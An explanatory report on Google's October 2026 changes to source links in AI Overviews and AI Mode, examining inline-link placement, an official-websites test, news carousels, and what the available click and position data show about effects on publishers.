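# Google's October 2026 changes to source links in AI Mode and AI Overviews

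## Google's AI answers and the announcement of 15 October 2026

AI Overviews and AI Mode are the two parts of Google Search in which an AI model writes an answer, with links to web pages. On 15 October 2026, Google announced five changes to those links. Some links move higher up the answer or appear more often, some gain pictures, and in one test the links lead to other pages on Google. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Boosts News And Link Visibility in AI Mode* (2026), an AFP news agency report, noted that brands and news publishers were warning of a sharp decline in their traffic.

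An AI Overview is a summary that Google places above its ordinary results for some searches, without being asked. Google launched the feature in May 2024. AI Mode followed in March 2025. It opens in a separate window and answers in a conversation, more fully and with more links than an AI Overview.

The older kind of results page lists web pages, each with a title, a web address and a line or two of text. The searcher picks one and goes to that site to read it. With an AI answer, the searcher starts reading on Google and can follow links in or around the text to check it or learn more.

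The user figures in circulation date from June 2026, when Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reported over 2.5 billion monthly active users for AI Overviews and over one billion for AI Mode. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, published four days after the October announcement, still used the June figures. The newer figure of one billion monthly users, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported on 28 October, is for the Gemini app, a separate chatbot (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

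Google's post does not define "user" for the June figures, and many people must be in both counts. AI Overviews appear without being requested, so the 2.5 billion presumably includes anyone who was shown one. The AI Mode figure is better evidence that people choose to search with AI.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI Mode queries are about three times longer than traditional searches, as Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, argues that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search are becoming one product. The distinction still matters for the October changes because one of the five applies only to AI Mode.

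### How Google makes an answer

Suppose someone asks who owes them a refund for a cancelled flight they booked through an agent, and when the money will arrive. No single page may cover all of this, so Google splits the question into smaller searches and runs them at the same time, a technique it calls query fan-out. One search might look for the airline's refund rules and another for what travel agents owe their customers. Owen (2026) writes in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* that Google then merges the results into one answer.

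Google presents fan-out as good for websites. Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, said in November that simultaneous queries across subtopics can help people find sites they might not have discovered otherwise, according to Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026). That is plausible, since more searches bring up more pages. But Google can also use a page in an answer because it matched a query that Google wrote rather than one a person typed, which makes it harder for the page's owner to work out why it appeared.

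The model draws on the pages Google has just retrieved, as well as on what it learned in training, to write its answer. This is usually called grounding. Google's June post introduced a switch that lets site owners decide whether their site may appear in AI answers and "help ground responses". A site that opts out gets no traffic from the AI features, so it cannot keep its links in the answers while withholding its text.

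A model from Google's Gemini family then writes the answer, and the choice of model depends on the date and the searcher's subscription. According to Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, Gemini 4 Hydrogen has been the default in AI Mode since 12 November 2026 and also answers the hardest AI Overview questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, a more powerful model, had been available in AI Mode only to subscribers on Google's Ultra plan. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*, reported that in November Google extended it to the Pro plan and removed the model's name from the top of the AI Mode screen. Two people who ask the same question may now get answers from different models, and the header no longer shows which model each person is using.

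In May 2026 Hema Budaraju, the Google vice president who later wrote the October announcement, said that the company was still improving "how we show and rank links" in AI answers (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways*, 2026). If Google ranks the links as well as the pages, a page could contribute to an answer and still get no prominent link in it. *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* (Southern, 2026) describes several kinds of link in AI Overviews that lead to different destinations, not all of them websites.

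Links also let a reader check the answer. Owen points out that Google reported no accuracy figures when it switched to Hydrogen, and advises people to open the links before relying on what the model wrote. Someone with money at stake, like the traveller waiting for a refund, has good reason to do that, but most people probably will not bother for a casual question.

### Why websites depend on the visit

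If the answer about the refund is complete, the traveller has little reason to open its source pages. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked ordinary results less often when an AI summary appeared, but EconoTimes notes that Pew did not establish that the summaries caused the difference.

Most websites earn money after a visitor arrives, by showing advertisements or selling subscriptions or goods, so a lost click costs them money. Google can still earn revenue from a search that ends on its own page, because it shows advertisements within and alongside AI Overviews. *Google begins wide rollout of ads in AI overview search results* (Heinzl, 2024) reported that the wide rollout of these advertisements began in October 2024.

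AI answers threaten some sites more than others. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of Search, said in a November interview that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". According to *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026), she gave examples of sites that AI can easily replace and of sites that it cannot. The refund question involves both kinds. An AI answer can restate a consumer site's explanation of the rules well enough that the traveller never needs the site, but the traveller still has to go to the airline to fill in its claim form.

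Google defends AI answers partly by pointing to growth in searches. The June post reported that people are more satisfied with Search and search more often, and Pichai said in October that queries were growing faster than at any time in five years. But searches can rise while visits to websites fall. In a hypothetical case where 40% of 100 searches lead to a click, websites get 40 visits. If searches grow to 110 and the share with a click drops to 30%, websites get 33. Google's reports of growth and publishers' reports of losses could therefore both be true, and settling the argument requires figures for clicks as well as searches.

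### The five changes

In the summary line of his October post, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, Budaraju (2026) promised "clearer links, context about sources, and more". The post announced Google's second set of five link changes in just over five months. Barry Schwartz, who has covered Google Search for many years, wrote in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again* (2026) that Google had changed its links "for the umpteenth time".

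*Google「AI による概要/AI モード」情報源WEBページにアクセスしやすく* (石井, 2026), a Japanese report, has the clearest breakdown by product. *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) has the most useful account of what Google did not disclose. Its publisher drafted the article with AI, and human editors then revised it. The table draws on both sources.

| Change | Product | Status on 15 October 2026 | What Google left unsaid |
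|---|---|---|---|
| Inline links, which sit on or beside words in the answer, appear more often and higher up | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Launched | How many answers contain inline links, and how large the increase is |
| A section at the top of some answers links to official websites and explains why each link could be useful | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Test | When the test will end or expand |
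| Article carousels, rows of news cards on developing topics, reach more countries and languages | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Expanding | Which countries and languages come next |
| Related-article links at the end of some answers gain thumbnails and "a more clickable design" | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Launched | Click-through rates for the new design |
| Names of creators and publishers in video results become links to their Search profiles, pages on Google that gather their work | AI Mode only | Test, which began that week | When the test will end or expand |

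Press coverage mixed up some of these details. The new thumbnails are on the related-article links. Li (2026), in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*, identifies these links as the "Dive Deeper" section. The cards in the news carousels also have pictures, so the two are easy to confuse.

The explanations of why a link is useful are part of the official-websites test. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions them in a separate sentence about AI Mode and AI Overviews in general, so a reader could think every link in an answer will come with one. Gangwar also places the official-websites section in AI Mode, while 石井 lists it for both products.

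According to the AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, the carousels are expanding "worldwide". Abu-Fadel mentions only additional locations and languages, without naming any. The creator-name test has a limited reach because Search profiles so far exist only in the United States, and only for creators with a sizeable following, according to Gangwar.

The largest gap, which applies to all five changes, is that Google gave no click-through rates for the new placements and did not explain how it will judge whether they succeed. Abu-Fadel found only a promise to "keep refining these experiences based on what works best", which does not specify what "works" means or for whom. The announcement's one growth figure was that the number of people who use Preferred Sources, Google's feature for choosing news sites to see more often, had risen more than sevenfold since the start of the year. This figure counts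 people who set a preference and does not measure how often they then visit the sites they chose.

Schwartz pressed Google about clicks, and Google replied that it would "introduce additional metrics over time". The same sentence had appeared in the June post four months earlier, and Google had made no firmer commitment since.

The status column records what Google announced in October, which may differ from what searchers have seen since. In late November, the first inline link appeared in the top third of an AI Overview about half the time, down from over 75% a few months earlier, according to *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026).

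Other changes to Search also complicate comparisons of website traffic before and after 15 October. Google began a core update, one of its periodic broad revisions of how it ranks pages, on 10 November, and Hydrogen became the default model two days later. Website owners therefore have less than four weeks of data after 15 October before these changes could also have affected their traffic.

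## Inline links placed higher in the answer

An inline link sits on or beside the words it relates to, so readers come across it while they are still reading the answer. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) gives the example of a search about a California bike trip. The answer is a set of bullet points about the route, with a link to a Pacific coast touring guide next to the bullet about terrain and a link to a blog post with training suggestions next to the one about daily mileage.

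Google groups source cards in a row or side panel, apart from the text, and each card describes one web page. A cyclist who doubts the daily mileage in an answer has to guess which card to open. Some links at the end of an answer are only suggestions for further reading. Search Engine Journal noted that the related articles section Google added in May 2026 can include pages the answer does not cite.

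In spring 2025, Search Engine Land found that underlined words in AI Overviews opened a new Google search instead of another website, while small link icons opened a side panel with links to publishers. A count of inline links can vary greatly depending on which of these it includes.

### How links moved into the text

Google's early designs kept most links outside the text. In August 2024, it introduced a link display on the right-hand side of AI Overviews, which it announced in *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*. It was also testing links within the text. Google's *Expanding the helpfulness of AI Overviews* described the results of that test as "early, positive" and said the links were "driving higher traffic to publisher sites", but it did not give the size of the increase or explain what Google compared the links with.

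By February 2025, some AI Overviews had more than 60 links and citations, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Will Searchers Click On Links Within Google AI Overviews* (2025), which predicted that nobody would click on them. It suggested that a searcher shown three to five links might at least click one by accident.

On 25 August 2025, Google's Robby Stein announced in a series of posts that AI Mode would have embedded link carousels, which are rows of source cards inside the answer. They launched on desktop, with mobile support "coming soon". According to PPC Land, Stein said people prefer links inside the answer and click them more readily when they have "more context on what they're clicking".

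Stein compared some links in AI Mode with others, which cannot show whether AI answers reduce people's interest in the original sources. PPC Land took the comparison as evidence that they do not. A better link in an AI answer could still get fewer clicks than an ordinary search result would have got without the AI answer. Stein gave no click-through rates for either design. In one reply to him, Nate Hake asked why Google would not share figures on clicks out to websites.

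In the same messages, Stein described an update to the model that places inline links. Google was training it to recognise where in an answer people would probably "want to click out", whether to check a source or to read further. PPC Land reported that the training uses click data, which is plausible, but Stein did not specify the data in his quoted remarks. He warned that links might fluctuate for a few weeks during the rollout and called the work on links an ongoing effort. Search Engine Journal quoted him as saying that the "long term north star" was "to show more inline links".

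On 10 December 2025, Stein and Jaffer Zaidi, Google's vice president for global news partnerships, announced several features for websites. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) presented them as ways to connect people with sources they trust. Google was increasing the number of inline links in AI Mode and changing their design. It was also adding "contextual introductions" to embedded links, short statements of why a page might be worth visiting. Search Engine Land's *Google updates links in AI Mode and expands Web Guide test* connected these changes with what Stein had promised in August.

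Search Engine Roundtable later added a note with a live example to *Google AI Mode Links Updated & Adds Contextual Introductions* (2025), which suggested that the introductions might be rolling out in February 2026. If so, a study that dated the change from the December announcement would have included about two months of the old design in its "after" period.

In February 2026, Google also changed how it shows groups of links in AI Overviews and AI Mode. On desktop, moving the pointer over a group now opened a pop-up. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Link Update, Click Share Data & ChatGPT Fan-Outs* reported that the pop-up showed site names, site icons and short descriptions, and contrasted it with the older inline citations, which were small and easy to miss. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Stein also promised "more descriptive and prominent link icons" on desktop and mobile.

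On 6 May 2026, Google announced the links beside relevant text that Budaraju illustrated with the bike trip. Before that, according to PPC Land, links usually appeared at the end of answers or in source panels. But Google had been promising more inline links since August 2025, so the announcement probably meant more of them rather than a new feature.

The May update also added previews for inline links. In Google's example, someone asks where to renew a passport and hovers over a link in the answer. A small box shows the page's title and that it belongs to the US Department of State. Budaraju explained that people may hesitate to click if they aren't sure where a link leads. The previews are for desktop, so phone users have to judge a link by its icon or wording.

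Google's June post for website owners confirmed that it had increased the number of inline links and was still trying out new designs.

### What changed in October

In the October announcement, Google described "continued and substantial increases" in the presence of inline links, Abu-Fadel reported. Google was also updating its systems so that the links would appear "higher up in responses more frequently", as quoted by Li. At least some of the increase in number had therefore already happened, while the change in position was still under way. Comparing answers from the week before the announcement with those from the week after could miss much of the increase.

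"Substantial" and "more frequently" are too vague to test. "Substantial" could describe a rise from two links per answer to three, or from two to ten. Links would appear "more frequently" in the opening paragraph whether the share of answers with one there rose from 10% to 12% or from 10% to 60%. Seyfferth (2026) mentioned Google's lack of figures in the headline of *Google setzt mehr Links in AI Overviews und AI Mode*, his article for the German web magazine Dr. Web.

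The October aim also doesn't quite fit Stein's account from 2025. He wanted the model to put links where people are likely to want to leave the answer, which is not always near the top. An answer for the traveller with the cancelled flight might begin by explaining who owes the refund and end by telling the traveller to fill in the airline's claim form. The traveller most needs a link beside that last instruction. Google could add a second link near the top, but moving the only one there would make it less useful.

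### Why position might matter

The simplest argument for an early link is that more people will see it. Google has often shown only part of an AI Overview at first, with the rest behind a "Show more" button. Searchers must press that button before they can see or click a link in the hidden part.

This began to change in August 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reported that Google was testing AI Overviews that expand into a much fuller answer without the searcher pressing the button. A Google spokesperson said this happens for topics where the company's systems determine it is most useful. The links in the fuller answer are no longer hidden, but the searcher has to scroll to reach the later ones, and the ordinary results move much further down the page. A site that used to rely on its place in those results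 may now get its first chance of a visit from an inline link near the top of the answer.

However, searchers often find what they wanted at the top of an answer. If someone asks how long a passport lasts, the first sentence can answer the question, and a link beside it is useful mainly to a reader who doubts it. Search Engine Journal said of the May changes that a source link close to a claim might make people more inclined to click, but would make no difference to searches the answer fully satisfies. Seer Interactive's *Google's AI Overviews*, an early analysis from a marketing agency, took a similar view. It describes an initial expectation that people would find everything they needed in the summary without clicking through, and judges this "mostly right, with some exceptions".

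The effect of a link's position probably depends on the question. Cyclists planning a long trip may want the full touring guide however good the summary is, and they are more likely to open it if they see the link early. Moving the link higher would help a site much less if its page contains only one fact.

More links can also mean fewer clicks for each site. For example, an answer with four links might get 8 clicks per 1,000 appearances, or two per link. If Google raises the number of links to 12 and total clicks rise to 12, websites as a group get 50% more visits, but the average link gets only one click. Sites that were already in the answer could lose visits even as Google accurately reports that total clicks have increased.

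### Evidence on clicks

Google's disclosures about clicks mostly concern the context given with a link. Stein's statement was about links embedded with more information around them. Budaraju wrote in a May post that people in early testing were "significantly more likely" to click links labelled as their own news subscriptions. Both findings suggest that people click more when they know what they will get, but neither shows how moving the same link up the page affects clicks.

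An independent study by the Pew Research Center found that when a search produced an AI summary, people very rarely clicked on the sources it cited. Pew collected the web addresses that 900 American adults visited from 1 to 31 March 2025, using a tracking app they had agreed to install. This is more reliable than asking people to remember what they clicked. But the data is from before Stein's carousels and the changes that followed, so it cannot show whether the new designs, which are meant to fix this problem, have worked.

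Seer Interactive's *How AI Overviews Are Impacting CTR* compared searches where an AI Overview cited the agency's clients with searches where it did not. The organic click-through rate, the share of impressions of unpaid results that led to a click, was 1.08% when the AI Overview cited the client and 0.6% when it did not.

Seer could not tell whether people had clicked the AI Overview or the ordinary result below it, so this difference does not measure the value of a link in the answer. Google may also be more likely to cite pages that already rank well or belong to well-known brands, and those pages would attract more clicks anyway. Seer compared cited sites with uncited ones, so the comparison does not separate early citations from late ones.

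One article on Search Engine Land argues that a top citation in an AI Overview can do as well as "a decent organic result", but not as well as one of the first three organic results. This is a practitioner's judgement, and it is consistent with a link's position mattering a good deal within the answer even if the answer as a whole sends few visits.

Google could separate these effects by showing two randomly chosen groups of searchers the same answer with the same links, but placing the first link near the top for one group and lower down for the other. Any difference in clicks would then be due to position. Google regularly tests designs on searchers and could run this experiment more easily than anyone else, but it released no such result with the October announcement.

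### Independent measurements of the links

No one appears to have published a count of links per answer before and after 15 October. The closest figures, from Peec AI, a company that analyses AI search results, measure different things.

In September, about three weeks before Google's announcement, Malte Landwehr of Peec AI reported that the share of AI Overviews with external links in the answer had risen from almost 0% to over 25%. This fits Google's later description of the increases as "continued". The figure does not measure how many links each answer had, because an AI Overview with one external link counts the same as one with ten. Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links* that the result did not "feel" right to him, since most of what he had been reporting pointed the other way. He also disclosed a small investment in Peec AI.

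The November finding that first links had moved down comes from the second measurement, which tracked link position. David Konitzny, also of Peec AI, reported that the first inline link came in the opening third of the answer in 76.8% of AI Overviews on 21 September, but in only 51.8% on 20 November. He saw two noticeable drops, around 9 October and 30 October. The first came shortly before Google promised higher links, and the second about two weeks after. The core update and the switch to Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November cannot explain these drops because both happened earlier.

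Schwartz called the decline "pretty wild to see" after Google had talked so much about its love of links. His article does not include the sample size or the searches and countries Peec AI tracked, so the figures may not apply to AI Overviews in general.

Konitzny's figures are also hard to reconcile with Landwehr's. Landwehr reported that only a little over a quarter of AI Overviews contained an external link in September, while Konitzny reported that at almost the same time more than three quarters had an inline link in their first third. The two figures cannot both be true of the same links in the same set of answers. Konitzny may have counted links that open a side panel or another Google page, or he may have left out AI Overviews that had no inline links.

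If Konitzny counted only AI Overviews with inline links, the share with an early link could have fallen because Google added links lower down in answers that previously had none. For example, if 77 of 100 AI Overviews with inline links have one in the first third, and Google then adds lower links to another 50 answers, the share falls from 77% to 51% (77 of 150) even though no existing link has moved. Google would have increased the number of links, as it said, without placing any of them higher. But if his percentages cover all AI Overviews, early links became less common in the answers he tracked, the opposite of what Google announced.

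The fuller answers that Google began testing in August could also explain the figure, though length alone would move it in the opposite direction. A first link that comes after 80 words is 40% of the way through a 200-word answer but only 20% of the way through a 400-word one. Longer answers would therefore raise the share of early links unless Google put much of the extra text before the first link. A link in the first third of a long answer can also be further down the screen than one in the middle of a short answer.

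Peec AI's two measurements cover only AI Overviews. For AI Mode, where Stein began this work, Google's claim is still the only evidence that there are more links and that they have moved up.

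## The test of an official-websites section

Google is testing a section at the top of AI answers that links to official pages where the searcher can finish a task or find exact information, and briefly explains why each page is useful. The section is for searches such as how to claim a refund, where hundreds of websites explain the process but people can usually file the claim on only one or two. 石井 describes the typical cases as procedures and applications that only a few official sites can handle.

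Schwartz summarised the official-websites section as "one or two links" to the right web page. Most of the other October changes give searchers more links to choose from, while here Google chooses for them. This can save people more time than a long list would, but it does more harm if Google picks the wrong site.

Gangwar and 石井 disagreed about whether the test covers AI Overviews as well as AI Mode, possibly because of Google's wording. Digital Matters' *More Links in AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) places the test in "Search AI experiences", which could cover both products, while the screenshot Schwartz published is from AI Mode.

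### From the question to the refund form

The screenshot's example is an airline refund. For the traveller who booked a cancelled flight through an agent, some of the smaller searches that Google runs will find pages that explain the rules, and at least one should find a page for filing a claim. Google then has to recognise that the traveller wants to file a claim as well as learn the rules, and put the claim page at the top.

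With the official-websites section, the traveller sees the form first, and any inline link next to the instruction to file a claim can stay where it is.

The section has to link to the right page on the right website. The traveller needs the airline's refund form. A link to the home page would leave them to start looking again, and the refund policy would mostly repeat what the AI answer has just explained. If the airline keeps its form behind a login, the best Google can do is link to the login page and explain what the traveller will find there.

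There is some evidence that Google's AI can cite pages other than a company's most prominent ones. *AI Overviews Appear on 82.5% of US Brand Searches* (Deda, 2026) found that 62% of the brand pages cited in AI Overviews did not rank in the top ten ordinary results. But a page deep inside a company's site can still be the wrong one for the task.

Choosing which site to link to is harder when the traveller booked through an agent. If the agent took the payment, the airline may send the traveller back to the agent, so a single link to the airline could waste the traveller's time. Links to both the airline and the agent would cover either case, as long as the explanation under each link makes clear when to use it. An explanation such as "For tickets bought directly from the airline" would do this, but the traveller couldn't choose between two links that were both described as "official refund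 page".

The traveller might also leave out the airline's name. Google then has no good reason to prefer any one airline's form, and the most useful official link may be a regulator's page on passengers' rights. The traveller could learn there who owes the refund, but would still need another search to claim it.

### When people already know which site they want

In a navigational search, the person has a particular website in mind. Someone who types "Apple" to reach Apple's site needs a link and very little explanation. The traveller knows what they want done but may not know whether the airline or the agent can do it. A search for an airline's name plus the word "refund" falls in between, because the person has chosen the site but still needs to find the right page.

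Brand-name searches are the closest proxy for navigational searches that tracking companies can easily count. The proxy is imperfect because people also search for a company's name to read news about it or find a shop. AI Overviews spread quickly across these searches just before the October announcement. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that the share of tracked brand searches with an AI Overview stayed near 27% for most of September, jumped to 90.5% on the 27th and then remained above 80%.

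Other checks also found AI Overviews on most brand searches. Chris Long tested about 100 brands and found AI Overviews for 93% of them, according to *Google AI Overviews Showing For Many Large Brand Names* (Schwartz, 2026). Schwartz tried several names and saw AI Overviews for all except Google and news publications. *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (Southern, 2026) described a similar pattern on 9 October, and Deda's US figure, published on 22 October, was 82.5%.

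These percentages come from different lists of brands, so the gaps between them mean little. Deda also found that the most searched brands were less likely to have an AI Overview. That is harder to reconcile with Long's figure, which was the highest of the three even though his list included Amazon, Reddit and other very famous names. His sample was small, and Google may also have changed something between his test and Deda's.

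In most of Schwartz's examples of navigational searches, the AI Overview appeared below the company's own result, so people could click through to the site before they reached the AI text. In the Adobe example, it appeared at the top. Schwartz minded the lower position less because the company's own listing still came first.

By 2 November, Google had moved many of these AI Overviews to the right-hand column, where they replaced knowledge panels, the boxes of facts Google shows about a company or person. Schwartz (2026) reported the move in *Google AI Overviews For Brands Move To Right Column*. David McSweeney, who had noticed the new layout on 31 October, said it applied to desktop and that some AI Overviews were further down the page instead. He thought the change was good.

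Schwartz also preferred the new position, but he doubted that AI would describe a brand as well as the brand's own website would. Deda found that 61% of the citations came from platforms that brands can manage or participate in. The other 39% came from sources where a company has less control over what people write about it, and some of that material may be more candid than the company's own pages.

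### The navigational card in AI Mode

On 4 December 2026, Google confirmed a feature for navigational searches in AI Mode. According to *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* (Schwartz, 2026), a search for "Apple" now produces a card that looks like the first listing on an ordinary results page. The card links to Apple's website and includes site links to particular pages within it. Sachin Patel first spotted the feature. Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, then told Schwartz on X that the company had "just rolled out that navigational site feature".

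AI Mode sometimes showed an AI answer below the card and sometimes showed only the card. Rajan Patel said Google intended to include an answer with more context. He offered to look into the missing answers and "see if it's a bug or just some non-determinism". A non-deterministic system can produce different results for the same search even if nobody has changed the system.

A missing AI answer could well be an improvement for someone who only wants to open Apple's website, because the card gives them the link with nothing else to read or scroll past. Someone who typed "Apple" to learn about the company would be worse off, because they chose AI Mode and got no AI answer. Google can't easily tell which of these a person wants when they type a single word, which may be why it wants to show both the card and the answer.

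Like the official-websites section, the card puts a company's own site at the top, but Patel did not describe it as the outcome of the October test. The card takes people to a site they have named, while the section is supposed to find a page for people who have described a task. Google also promised an explanation with each link in the section. A successful launch of the card is therefore weak evidence of how well Google can find the right refund form.

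### How Google decides what is official

Google has not disclosed how it decides whether a site is official. The decision is fairly easy for the Apple card, because the searcher has named a famous company with a well-known website. People searching for help with a task often don't name an organization. When someone asks how to replace a lost passport, Google has to work out which country they mean and which government body issues the passport before it can look for that body's website.

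A web address can help identify some official sites. In the United States, a private company cannot register an address ending in .gov, so the ending is good evidence that a site belongs to a government body. An airline's address usually ends in .com, and anyone can buy one of those, so Google would need other evidence to tell the airline's site from one with a similar name. Google has not published what evidence it uses.

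Some sites are official only for some purposes. The travel agent's site is the official place to manage a booking made there, but not for the airline's other customers. Some governments hire private companies to take visa applications, so the correct page may look commercial and charge a fee. A rule that always favoured government addresses would get that case wrong.

Charities raise a different problem, because a national charity and its local branch may both be official even if only one of them runs the helpline or accepts the application. Another charity might publish a guide to filling in a government benefits form that is much easier to follow than the government's page, but the charity cannot approve the claim. If Google interprets "official" strictly, it would leave that charity out of the section, even for the people who most need its help.

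Without published criteria, an organisation that Google leaves out of the section cannot tell why. Google may not have recognised its site as official, may have recognised it but chosen a different page, or may have decided that the search did not need the section. Each case would require a different response from the organisation, though it may be unable to do anything about the last.

Google has not disclosed which queries qualify either. Schwartz's summary refers to queries that deserve the links, which leaves the decision to Google. Searches about refunds and visa applications are clear cases. Searches about medical symptoms or how to vote are harder, because an official site may have exact information while many people also want independent advice.

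The geographical scope of the tests is just as unclear. Digital Matters notes that Google named no countries. This matters more than it would for a change in a link's appearance, because the right official site depends on where the searcher lives. A system that works well in one country could do much worse in another where public bodies have less consistent web addresses or spread their forms across several sites.

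### False contact details and impostor sites

Google warns on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". It advises people to check important information in more than one place and to open the supporting links. This is sensible advice for most facts, but it works less well for a company's phone number, because a fraudster can put the same false number on several websites. A reader who compares those sites will find that they agree.

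A refund is a good opportunity for this kind of fraud because the traveller expects to be asked for card details. Suppose the traveller asks for the airline's customer service number and the AI answer contains a fraudster's number. The traveller calls, hands over the card details so that the refund can go through, and notices nothing odd until money leaves the account.

An official-websites section could prevent this if the traveller used it. The search seems to fit the purpose of the test because the traveller needs an exact phone number, which can be checked on the airline's own site. A link to the airline's contact page would be better evidence than several unofficial pages that agree with each other.

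A traveller who sees a phone number in the answer has no obvious need to open a link, so the official-websites section protects only people who click it or notice that the number doesn't match the official page. Google could strengthen the protection by taking phone numbers in the answer only from the official pages it links to. It could also leave the number out and send people to the contact page, which would be safer but require an extra click.

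The section could make things worse if Google chose an impostor's site. People are a little suspicious of unfamiliar web addresses, but they would be much less so if Google put the link at the top of the answer and explained why it was useful. If Google chose correctly 99% of the time and a million people used the section, 10,000 of them would still go to a wrong site. Most of those sites would probably be harmless, such as an old page or the wrong department, but even a small number of fraudulent ones could be costly.

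For that reason, Google would do well to leave the section out when it is unsure. The traveller would lose a convenient link but could still use the rest of the answer. If the official section contained a wrong link, the traveller could lose the refund and more.

### Who gains and who may lose

Digital Matters considers the official-websites section the most useful of the October changes for nonprofits and associations, but also the least certain. It argues that a site may benefit when it is the only place to do a task. For example, if a professional association registers people for an exam, everyone who wants to sit the exam has to visit the association's site.

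Government agencies could benefit from an official-websites section even though they do not usually need visits to sell advertising. They want people to use the right form and avoid companies that charge for a free service. If the section works, an agency might get fewer phone calls and incorrect applications. Some of the visits it brings would have happened anyway, since people who need a passport will usually keep looking until they find the right site.

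A visit to an airline's refund form may save the airline a phone call, but it also makes it easier for the customer to get money back. The airline would much rather have visits from customers who are ready to buy a ticket, and the evidence on those is less encouraging. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Only Shows Links To Google Flights*, described a weekend of flight searches in AI Mode in which every link in the answers led to Google Flights, Google's own flight-search service.

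These were one person's searches, and he was looking for flight information rather than a refund. Still, they suggest that Google may link to airlines when a customer wants a refund but keep the customer on its own pages when they might buy a ticket, which would be awkward for airlines. Schwartz said this would interest officials who enforce the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat their own services.

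Hotels may have done better. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode With Direct Hotel Booking Links Inside Responses* (2026) reports that Brad Brewer posted a screenshot in May 2026 of AI Mode with links to official hotel websites beside those of online travel agencies. The article called this a likely win for hotels, which could get direct visits from the answer, but its writer could not reproduce the result and thought it might be only a test.

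Sites that explain a task but do not let users complete it, such as a consumer guide to airline refunds, are likely to lose visits. The guide already competes with the AI answer, and the new section would place one or two more links above its own. A traveller who files a claim through the airline's link and then stops searching has had a good experience with Google Search, but the guide gets no visit, even if Google used its text to write the answer.

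News sites face the same problem when they publish practical articles, such as how to claim compensation after an airline cancels flights. Their original reporting on the cancellations is harder to replace, because the airline is unlikely to publish a critical account of its own failures. The official-websites section will therefore probably take more visits away from practical articles than from reporting.

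This could also leave the traveller less well informed. The airline is the right place to file a claim, but it has a financial interest in what the traveller claims. For instance, it might show a voucher more prominently than a cash refund, where an independent guide would put the cash first. An answer with the airline's form at the top and a prominent link to independent advice further down would serve the traveller better than the form alone.

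### How to tell whether it works

Abu-Fadel quotes Google as saying that the October changes aim to make exploring the web "simpler, more visual, and more engaging". Simplicity is a reasonable goal for the refund form, but engagement is not. The traveller wants to finish quickly, not explore, so a short visit to one page could be a complete success. A longer visit might mean that the form was confusing.

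Clicks would not settle the matter either, since many people might click the top link only because of its position, then find that it leads to the wrong company. Google could measure how often people return to Search and try again soon after clicking, and the airline could count how many visitors from Google submit the form. Neither company alone has all the information, because the airline does not know who needed the form and never found it, and Google may not know whether the claim went through.

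Google has not explained how it will measure success. On 1 December it announced new Search Console insights for AI features in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). Even with very detailed data about a site's links in Search, the site's owner would also need the site's own records to tell whether people finished what they came to do.

Digital Matters advises site owners to mark 15 October in their reports and watch the impressions and clicks for their most important pages. This is worth doing for the changes Google has launched, but it is a poor way to judge this test because site owners don't know which searchers saw the section, or whether any did. Most brand searches for airlines also had no AI Overview in early September but had one in November, so an airline comparing those periods would be measuring the effect of that change too.

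A randomised experiment would be fairer here too. Google could compare how many people reached the right page, and how many had to search again, with and without the section. It should also check by hand how often the section listed the wrong site as official, since people fooled by an impostor site may not search again.

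## News carousels and related-article thumbnails

For some news searches, Google puts an article carousel inside the AI answer. News searches rarely have one right destination, so the official-websites section seldom suits them. If an airline cancels hundreds of flights in a morning, many outlets will cover it, and one searcher may want a local report from the airport while another wants an analysis of the airline's finances.

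### When a carousel appears

Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, a post from late May 2026, introduced the carousels for "some searches" about a developing topic. Google reasoned that people searching for the latest news often want to read an article, but that some context and a range of options help them choose one. In its example, the answer to a question about "Super El Niños" gives a little context and then a prominent carousel. Google did not explain how it decides that a topic is developing.

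The short introduction may matter to publishers as much as the cards do. Readers learn less from two sentences on the cancelled flights than from a full summary, so they have more reason to open an article.

Each card shows a headline, a picture and the outlet's name, and links to the article. The card can also carry a label if the searcher has chosen that outlet as a Preferred Source.

Google announced a similar carousel for searches where people want to hear from others. It links to forums, online discussions and social media. Google's example was a question about a sea lion called Chonkers. News outlets gain nothing from a carousel that contains only such posts.

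### From AI Overviews to AI Mode

Reports date the first news carousels to either May or June 2026. Google announced them in late May, but Tobitt reports in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (2026) that the rollout began in June. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) also dates their release in AI Overviews to June. June is therefore the better starting point for a publisher looking for an effect on its traffic.

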